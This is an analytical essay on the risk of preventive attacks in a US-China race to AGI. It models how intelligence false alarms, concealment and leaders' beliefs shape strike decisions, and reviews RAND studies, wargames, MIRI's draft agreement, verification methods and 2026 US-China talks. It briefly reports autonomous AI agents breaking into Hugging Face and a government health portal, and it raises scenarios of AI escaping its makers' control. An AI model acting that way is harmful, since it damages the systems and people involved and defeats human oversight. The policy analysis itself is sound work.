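A simple rule shows how the quality of intelligence affects the decision. Let *p* be the probability that a rival's programme is dangerous, *e* the chance that a strike stops it, *L* the loss the attacker fears if nobody stops it, and *C* the cost of attacking, including retaliation. On average, an attack pays when

p × e × L > C

The attacker therefore needs *p* to be higher than C ÷ (e × L). This rule helps show which disagreements would change the decision, though it leaves out the option of waiting and real leaders don't calculate like this.

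In an illustrative case, 100 of 1,000 AI programmes are dangerous, so *p* is 10 per cent before any intelligence arrives. An intelligence agency correctly flags 80 of the dangerous programmes. If its false-alarm rate is 20 per cent, it also flags 180 of the 900 harmless ones, so only 80 of its 260 alarms are correct and a flagged programme has a 31 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, there are only 45 false alarms, and the chance is 64 per cent.

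Suppose a strike works half the time (e = 0.5), the feared loss is 100 and the attacker loses 30 by striking. An attack is worthwhile only if *p* is above 60 per cent, so only the better alarm justifies one. If the feared loss is 300, the threshold falls to 20 per cent and even the poorer alarm is enough. If the feared loss is 1,000, the threshold is 6 per cent, and a government with no intelligence at all would attack every programme, because the original probability of 10 per cent already exceeds the threshold.

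This table gives the number of attacks for every 1,000 programmes, with the number that hit harmless programmes in brackets.

| Feared loss | No intelligence | 20% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 125 (45) |
| 300 | 0 | 260 (180) | 125 (45) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 (900) | 260 (180) | 125 (45) |

So poor intelligence restrains a moderately frightened government but makes a very frightened one more likely to attack. Improving the alarm leads the moderately frightened government to attack when it otherwise wouldn't have, but more than halves the number of attacks by a government that fears a loss of 300.

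The cost of attacking matters at least as much. If it were 150 instead of 30, a government that feared a loss of 300 would need to be 100 per cent certain, and no intelligence would be good enough. This may well be true of a strike on a nuclear power. Hacking requires far less certainty. With a cost of 3 and a one-in-four chance of success, it is worthwhile at a feared loss of 100 whenever *p* is above 12 per cent, and the poorer alarm puts *p* well above that. Weak evidence is therefore much more likely to lead to covert sabotage of a harmless project than to a missile strike.

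The rule also helps quantify Debs and Monteiro's point about effective attacks. Suppose the attacker has no intelligence and racing costs the developer enough for the threat to matter. The developer will then race just often enough to leave the attacker undecided, so the probability that it is racing will equal the bar. With a feared loss of 100 and a cost of 30, the bar is 60 per cent if strikes work half the time, and 40 per cent of attacks hit a developer that was not racing. If strikes always work, the bar drops to 30 per cent and that share rises to 70 per cent.

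### False alarms weaken deterrence

A threat of attack deters a rival only if the rival can make an attack less likely by holding back, so a government that is quick to attack is not necessarily good at deterring its rivals.

The government that fears a loss of 300 and attacks after every alarm hits 80 per cent of dangerous programmes, whichever alarm it uses. A developer that holds back can cut its risk of attack from 80 per cent to 5 per cent if the government has the better alarm, but only to 20 per cent if it has the poorer one. The poorer alarm therefore leads to more than twice as many attacks and gives developers less reason to hold back.

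The difference affects how much damage the attacker must threaten. Suppose the developer values success at 100. The government attacks 80 per cent of racers and half of those attacks fail, so racing succeeds 60 per cent of the time. With the better alarm, holding back becomes the better choice once each attack would do more than 80 units of other damage. With the poorer alarm, the figure is 100. At a false-alarm rate of 50 per cent it is 200, and at 80 per cent no amount of damage would be enough, because holding back would no longer reduce the developer's chance of being attacked. Threats of greater damage are also harder to believe, because carrying them out would probably bring greater retaliation.

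This gets worse over time, because a developer that holds back must avoid a false alarm every year. If the false-alarm rate is 20 per cent a year and each year's mistakes are independent, a harmless programme has a 67 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm in five years. At 5 per cent a year, the chance is 23 per cent.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that might agree to restrain their AI programmes but can't directly see whether the other is cheating. In the model, the fear of causing a catastrophe it would share partly deters a state from cheating. That fear doesn't deter a state that cheats simply to get AGI first, so its rival has to be able to detect the cheating. As both states come to believe that AGI is near, less time remains to punish a cheat, so detection deters less. This is a problem for MAIM, because its threat is supposed to matter most at that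 stage.

### What leaders believe

In the worked example, the government knew that a tenth of programmes were dangerous. Nobody knows the share for AI, so a leader has to guess, and that guess can matter more than the quality of the alarm. A leader who initially sees a 30 per cent chance that a programme is dangerous will raise that to 63 per cent after one of the poorer alarms, which is enough to attack even when the feared loss is only 100. A leader who starts at 1 per cent will reach only 14 per cent after one of the better alarms, which isn't enough even when the feared loss is 300. The two leaders could read the same intelligence report, reason correctly and reach opposite decisions.

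The most direct study of these pressures is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a working paper that RAND later published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Burdette and Demelash apply a framework of variables that shape the pressure for a preventive attack to AGI, and analyse three scenarios in which that pressure might lead to an attack. They assume that AI keeps progressing rapidly towards AGI and ask what the political effects would be.

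Writers on preventive war have long argued about a handful of questions, most of which correspond to a term in the rule, and AGI makes all of them harder to answer:

- *How much power will shift, and how soon?* This determines much of the feared loss. MAIM's authors think the shift could be sudden and permanent, while Stokes thinks it may be slow.
- *What will the rival do with the power?* A state may tolerate a stronger neighbour if it expects to be left alone. The most extreme fear is that a rival would use AI to end the country's independence.
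- *Would an attack work?* Weights and methods can survive a strike on a data centre, so the attacker may gain only months.
- *What would it cost?* Against a nuclear power, nobody can put an upper limit on this.
- *Is there another way to keep up?* A state that could steal the rival's model or catch up by itself has less to gain from a war.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

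If uncertainty discourages attacks, a state that already has AGI should be more likely to attack a rival's project than a state without it. It knows what the technology can do, so it has less reason to doubt that a second AGI would matter. Its own AGI may also help it sabotage the project or defend itself afterwards. A state without AGI has to guess what the technology can do, and it would be attacking an opponent that may already be pulling ahead. But during its nuclear monopoly, the United States knew what a bomb could do and still didn't attack the Soviet Union.

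If Burdette and Demelash are right, MAIM relies mainly on the less likely kind of attack, one by a state that wants to prevent a rival's monopoly. Their findings also imply that the winner of the race might attack the runner-up, a danger that MAIM's critics discuss much less than an attack by the loser.

These results depend heavily on leaders' beliefs. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) concludes from the results that if belief in powerful AI makes war more likely, informing policymakers about it could be dangerous, although he notes that most people would say it is crazy to keep them uninformed. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which has spent years telling governments how powerful AI may become. One partial answer is that a policymaker could take powerful AI seriously and also learn how little a strike would probably achieve.

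Several other scholars distinguish what AGI could do from what leaders fear it could do. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon, like Delaney, doubts that AGI would let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. The attacker could never test such an operation in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep other ways of delivering them. If leaders accepted this argument, they would fear a smaller loss and be less tempted to attack.

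Karl Mueller, in the same collection, replies in effect that even if a disarming strike is a technical fantasy, a leader who fears that a rival is close to being able to launch one may act on that fear. Brundage warns that such a state might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first". David Frelinger adds in *AGI Rideout* (2026), a RAND podcast about the strategy he wrote with Mueller, that the whole contest is about expectations for the future, which leaves much room for misunderstanding and "self-induced fears".

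A government with worrying evidence about a rival can respond by spending more on its own AI instead of attacking. That is usually cheaper than a war and easier to reverse if the evidence turns out to be wrong. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and speeding up at the expense of safety. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks, both tend to speed up, though both might be better off if they slowed down together. The model assumes that the countries have the same information and can't attack each other, so it can't show how bad intelligence affects the risk of war.

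### How people behave in exercises

Since nobody has faced this decision in reality, researchers have asked people to simulate it in games. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces one called Breakwater, in which the United States and China compete to develop advanced AI. RAND designed it to study when a competitor might use cyberattacks or military force to slow its rival, how beliefs about the speed and direction of AI progress affect strategy and willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable over time. The game includes attacks meant to protect a lead as well as attacks meant to stop the other side from reaching AGI first, so researchers could eventually use it to test Burdette and Demelash's comparison.

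RAND published that paper in April 2026 and appropriately calls its contents "initial observations and hypotheses from early plays". A few plays can suggest which beliefs to vary in later plays, but they can't reliably show how often attacks would occur.

An earlier RAND exercise, Cyber Surprise, produced more definite results about decisions under poor intelligence. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes six sessions held in 2025 in which RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior national security officials played the cabinet-level committee that advises the president in emergencies. In the scenario, China has an AI system called LING MAO that finds and repairs software flaws, and American spies suddenly start losing access to Chinese networks. Within days, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telecommunications firms.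 The evidence points towards China but doesn't show whether its government ordered the attacks, the AI was acting outside its operators' control, or someone else was exploiting the confusion.

The players had little reliable information about what the Chinese system could do, or even about how advanced comparable American models were. Many still wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before they lost it. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power and thought this could justify risking retaliation.

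This is some evidence that poor intelligence doesn't reliably make people cautious. But the scenario pushed the participants towards action, because someone was already attacking the United States and they could see that waiting would destroy their access. They also mostly favoured sabotage and cyber operations, as the rule would predict when an attack has little downside. Their behaviour is weaker evidence of whether they would have bombed a data centre on the same intelligence.

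Predd and colleagues ran an exercise in which China announces a huge AGI project. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which suggests that beliefs affected those players too.

### Waiting for better evidence

In his essay for AI Frontiers, Arnold describes the dilemma of a superpower that sees uncertain signs of an imminent breakthrough by its rival. It can wait for information that might settle the question, or it can attack in the belief that retaliation would be less bad than permanent domination by that rival. If waiting is a mistake, it may never get another chance to attack.

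A government can gain a lot by waiting for a second alarm. In the worked example, one alarm from the poorer system raises the probability of danger from 10 to 31 per cent. A second, independent alarm raises it to 64 per cent, as high as after a single alarm from the better system. If the second alarm doesn't come, the probability falls back to 10 per cent and the government has avoided a probable mistake.

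But a strike may become less effective while the government waits, as the rival finishes training its model or spreads its chips across more sites. For the government that fears a loss of 300, waiting for a second alarm is still the better choice unless a strike's chance of success falls from 50 per cent to below about 38 per cent. So it is sensible to wait for a quick check on a slow-moving project, but a long wait may not be sensible if the rival's AI is improving itself. The calculation also assumes that the second alarm is independent of the first, which it wouldn't be if two agencies relied on the same defector.

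In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps, who compiled the data on attacks on nuclear programmes with Fuhrmann, argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. A shorter period would leave less time for false alarms. If a harmless programme has a 20 per cent chance of setting one off each year, the chance of at least one is 36 per cent over two years and 67 per cent over five. But a faster race also leaves less time to check each alarm, and Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because it encourages companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument seems to depend mostly on transparency, which fierce competition gives states a reason to avoid.

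### Fear of the other side's fear

Arnold also worries about a spiral. A state close to superintelligence may expect its rival to attack and decide to attack first. The rival can foresee this, so it has a reason to attack even sooner. Schelling described the same problem in 1960 as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Such an attack would be pre-emptive in the strict sense and could happen even if neither government had originally wanted one.

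False positives could start such a spiral. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. If Washington then prepared sabotage, China might detect the preparations and respond, which the Americans would take as proof that they had been right.

The spiral is probably less powerful than Arnold suggests when both sides have nuclear weapons. If the United States feared a Chinese strike on its data centres, bombing China's data centres wouldn't make it much safer. It would have to destroy the missiles, aircraft or hackers that China would use, and attacking the missiles could look like the start of a nuclear war. China wouldn't gain safety by striking first either, because the United States could lose every data centre and still retaliate. Hacking is more worrying,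 because each side might want to use its secret access to the other's laboratories before that access was discovered and closed off. The Cyber Surprise players reasoned in much this way.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models American and Chinese choices as a series of mathematical games, in which the possibility of pre-emptive strikes adds to the instability. The later games include dangers that both countries share, such as the misuse of AI or a system its makers can't control, which could give them a reason to co-operate.

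### Deception

A state that fears sabotage may also make its rivals' intelligence worse by hiding its progress. Mueller lists concealment among the ways to make an attack look unlikely to succeed. In the worked example, suppose concealment halves the share of dangerous programmes that set off the poorer alarm, from 80 to 40 per cent. An alarm then means an 18 per cent chance of danger instead of 31 per cent. That is just under the 20 per cent bar for a government that fears a loss of 300, so that government would no longer attack.

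However, the lack of an alarm becomes less reassuring, because the chance that a programme with no alarm is dangerous rises from under 3 per cent to nearly 8 per cent. If a government fears a loss of 1,000, it attacks whenever that chance exceeds 6 per cent, so it would now attack even programmes that set off no alarm. Concealment therefore protects a developer from a rival that fears a smaller loss but can provoke one that fears a loss this large, and the developer may not know which it faces.

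States and companies can also exaggerate their capabilities. Saddam Hussein told his American interrogator after his capture that he had kept others guessing about his weapons partly because he didn't want to look weak to Iran. An intelligence agency that took AI companies' boasts about AGI at face value would raise more false alarms about companies that had nothing dangerous to hide.

Using AI to analyse intelligence may introduce further mistakes. Al Bayan, a Dubai newspaper, cites an analysis in the American magazine The National Interest of an incident on 26 September, in which an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo in the Middle East as material for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials learned that the information was false. The account needs confirmation. If it's accurate, the error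 led to military preparations even though a ship is much easier to inspect than a training run.

The "missile gap" is another example in the same analysis. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, many Americans feared that it was far ahead in long-range missiles, although the United States was ahead. In September 1961, after reconnaissance satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers able to reach the United States to between 10 and 25. By then the false alarm had helped to speed up the American missile programme, but it hadn't led to an attack. Satellite photographs could correct the mistake because missile launchers are recognisable from above.

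## Could inspection and agreed limits make up for poor intelligence?

The United States could count Soviet missile launchers with satellites, but satellites can't detect an intelligence recursion. A government that wants to know whether its rival has started one has to steal the information or persuade the rival to share it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that rivals will do some of the showing. They propose several safeguards to make MAIM less dangerous:

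- states declare their escalation ladders in advance, so that nobody mistakes a small act of sabotage for the start of a war;
- companies build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people;
- states become more open about their AI projects;
- AI systems help to inspect those projects, and reveal only whether a project keeps to the agreed limits.

Very little of this exists. Neither the United States nor China has published an escalation ladder. Some large data centres are remote, but mostly because land and power are cheap there. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, a city of about 600,000 people. American companies publish a fair amount about their models, but they choose what to publish. Nobody has publicly demonstrated an AI inspector that two rival governments would both trust.

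Moving data centres away from cities would make a threat to bomb them more believable, because a leader could more easily order a strike that killed only a few dozen technicians. It might also make war more likely for the same reason. In China, it could put data centres closer to missile silos, which would add to the risk of escalation.

The AI inspector is the most ambitious of these ideas. It resembles equipment that American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on in the late 1990s for inspecting nuclear warheads. The equipment would measure plutonium behind a screen and show only a red or green light, so that inspectors learned nothing about the weapon's design. No treaty has used it. One hard problem was proving to each side that the other hadn't tampered with the equipment. An AI inspector would make that problem worse, since it would contain billions of numbers that nobody can interpret.

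### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI has worked out the most detailed plan for agreed limits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up, so they want the rules to apply everywhere.

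The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek used about four times as many operations to train R1 as the ban would allow, and the threshold in the European Union's AI Act is ten times the ban's limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. The agreement would also restrict some research on algorithms, which a limit on computing wouldn't catch.

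The 16-chip cap matters because 16 H100s, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, would take about five years to do 10²⁴ operations. A hidden site with 1,000 of them would take a month, and Colossus 2 about 40 minutes. A yearly inspection of Colossus 2 would therefore be useless. The IAEA can space out its visits, but an AI inspector would have to watch a large site all the time.

The plan relies on sanctions to bring in reluctant countries. The accompanying draft treaty would also let members, as a last resort, sabotage or destroy facilities being used to build superintelligence. This is close to what Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, but with more procedure.

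Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, though new ways of developing AI could weaken it. They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, companies and investors would lose money, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They also admit that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

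### How would anyone check?

In a 2025 study, Scher and Thiergart found that many of the ideal technical solutions for checking an agreement aren't feasible yet, but that physical access to data centres can often replace them. Baker and colleagues, also writing in 2025, described six largely independent ways to check an agreement, three based on hardware and three on people. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the hardware.

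The simplest step is for each state to declare its large data centres so that the other can check the list against satellite images, which needs no new technology. This would miss undeclared sites that were too small or too well hidden to recognise from above. A list of data centres is also a list of targets, so a government that expects an attack has reason to leave some out. India and Pakistan have dealt with a similar difficulty under a 1988 agreement in which they promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these installations every January since 1992. Neither side inspects the other's sites, so the lists could be incomplete, but the practice has survived several crises.

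A chip register would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Registering new chips is fairly practical because so few companies make them. Older chips are harder because nobody knows who owns all of them. Scher and colleagues would use mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, electricity monitoring, intelligence work and short-notice inspections to look for the missing ones. China would also have to let outsiders check the output of its own chip factories, or the register would miss the chips that matter most to Washington.

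Even a complete register of chips wouldn't show what they were doing. Records kept on the chips themselves might, if the owner couldn't alter them. Under the MIRI plan, the coalition would still have to develop tamper-resistant chips, and would rely at first on inspectors with continuous physical access. To begin with, the records would need to show whether a chip was training a new model or running an old one. That distinction is becoming less clear, because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and rewarding its good attempts, and producing those attempts means running the model.

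Inspections could start before any new hardware was ready, and inspectors could ask to see whether people still directed a laboratory's research, which no satellite can show. But a company would have to let a rival's representatives into the building where it keeps its most valuable secrets. It would have reason to fear spying, because American intelligence agencies used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

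Whistleblowers can report things that leave no trace in hardware, such as forbidden work on algorithms. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret programme. Western governments badly underestimated the programme until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, seventeen years after the signing. States could quite quickly set up a protected way to report violations, but they can't count on anyone using it in time, because a Chinese researcher who exposed a secret state project, for example, would risk prison.

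Anyone cheating would have to get past all these methods. A secret project with 100,000 chips would need unregistered hardware, an unnoticed power supply and hundreds of people who kept quiet. A few researchers with a new algorithm and a small cluster would be much harder to catch, and such a group could do more as algorithms improve.

### Is a strike more believable if it enforces a rule?

An agreement would improve the evidence behind a threat. In the worked example about false alarms, an agency with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate was right about 64 per cent of the programmes it flagged. If inspections cut that rate to 1 per cent, the figure would rise to 90 per cent. Fewer false alarms would also give developers a better reason to keep to the limits. And if a government expelled the inspectors, everyone could see it.

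Better evidence wouldn't make retaliation any less painful, however. Strikes may also be impractical. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

North Korea is probably the closest historical test. In 1992 IAEA inspectors analysed samples from its nuclear site and found that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. The agency asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the agency reported the country to the UN Security Council. The United States now had evidence from an international body that North Korea had broken a treaty, and North Korea hadn't yet tested a bomb, but in 1994 the United States still chose a deal over an attack.

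Co-operating with inspectors hasn't always kept a country safe either. Inspectors had access to Osirak in 1981, Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2025, and each was attacked anyway. A government deciding whether to open its AI laboratories to inspectors would want more than a promise that inspection would protect it.

An agreed rule would help most against third countries. If the United States and China both wanted to stop a project in a small state, that state would have no powerful ally, except perhaps Russia, and would depend on one or both of the two powers for chips, so sanctions might well be enough. But using force against each other would still be very dangerous for the two powers. Both would sit on the Executive Council that runs MIRI's agreement, and neither is likely to approve an attack on itself.

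China's most believable answer to American cheating would be to leave the agreement and restart its own large training runs. This threat is much milder than a missile strike, but nobody would doubt that China would carry it out. It would deter cheating only if inspectors detected the cheating while China could still catch up.

### Strategies without a threat to attack

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy is meant to make the United States safer whatever China agrees to. They want the United States to have a more resilient AI ecosystem and to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities as these change. The strategy is meant to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI and leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, not to win the race or slow it down.

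Resilience is attractive because the United States could do most of the work alone, without inspectors or China's agreement. Its main weakness is that everyone would remain free to build superintelligence. It works well against a rival that gains an advantage gradually, but poorly against a system that escapes its makers' control or gives one state an overwhelming lead within months. China might also see tougher American data centres and new defences against Chinese weapons as preparation for a bid for dominance.

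Mazarr pays more attention to reassurance. His plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

- the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and Washington makes this an official doctrine;
- the United States improves its intelligence on AI programmes, and on accidents and misuse;
- it keeps investing, so that it never falls far enough behind to become desperate;
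- it makes its AI industry and the rest of society much harder to disrupt.

The last part matters most to him. He expects AI to cause a series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist's new pathogen or an attack on the power grid, which no strike on a Chinese data centre would prevent. He also concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

Two parts of Mazarr's plan work against each other. He wants the United States to be open about its posture, but he also proposes protecting its AI industry by "hiding, concealing and dispersing" parts of it. A Chinese analyst who discovered a concealed American data centre would probably not be reassured. The two governments could reduce this problem by declaring their sites and relying on hardening and spare capacity for protection.

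The plan's larger weakness is that it depends on AI progress being gradual. Mazarr argues that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and that many of its benefits will take years to appear. He says that most reports on official Chinese thinking also describe a gradual competition. But he accepts that this "could all change" if a single profound threshold appeared and one side faced strategic defeat. Since there is little reason to threaten strikes if progress is gradual, a promise not to strike would matter most if progress were sudden, which is also when it would be hardest to keep.

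### What have the United States and China agreed?

So far the United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other about accidents, and even that took years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a large American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, but its Chinese counterparts treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and wanted to talk about American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Joe Biden's national security adviser, says the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". In November 2024, Biden and Xi did agree that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

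The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held what China's Commerce Ministry called the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade talks, according to a CCTV News report on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn.

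Trump and Xi then announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in wording. The White House text refers to "Super Intelligence", but this is only Trump's preferred name for AI in general. It doesn't mean the two sides have started negotiating over superintelligence in the sense relevant to MAIM.

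The White House said the next exchange would happen by November, and China said it would happen in November. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?") reprints an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The article suggested that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side fails to report. Bessent expected something milder, an exchange of ways to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

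Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But no written statement from the talks mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account says only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, "An algorithm must not decide about life and death"). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

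It is unclear whether the separate dialogue took place, as there seems to be no public report that it was held or cancelled. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, and on 24 November a commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described it as due that month. None of the published agendas mentioned inspecting data centres or limiting training runs, so even a successful meeting would probably have left monitoring for later.

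The incident channel could still keep one government from mistaking a break-in by autonomous agents for a deliberate attack by the other. In 2026 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Australian government health portal. If similar agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might take it for the sort of sabotage that MAIM describes. A hotline would give the two governments a way to discuss such an incident, though Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it isn't clear how either would convince the other that it wasn't a deliberate attack.

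The incident channel's usefulness depends on details the governments haven't published. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The channel would also work only if both governments answered it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. And China wouldn't learn from a channel for accidents whether an American laboratory had started a recursion, because a recursion that was going well wouldn't be an incident.

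Limits with inspections look much less likely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the dialogue to continue, but he told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. Trump reportedly said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi both wanted regulations (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*), but he has also said that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. The leading country has the most to lose from a limit, and its rival may suspect that the limit is meant to keep it behind.

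Opinion can change quickly, as it did after Mythos, and a serious accident might make inspections seem reasonable to people who now reject them. Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in early December. Their armed forces were still trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents, and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports slow progress. Putting inspectors inside each other's AI laboratories would be much harder.
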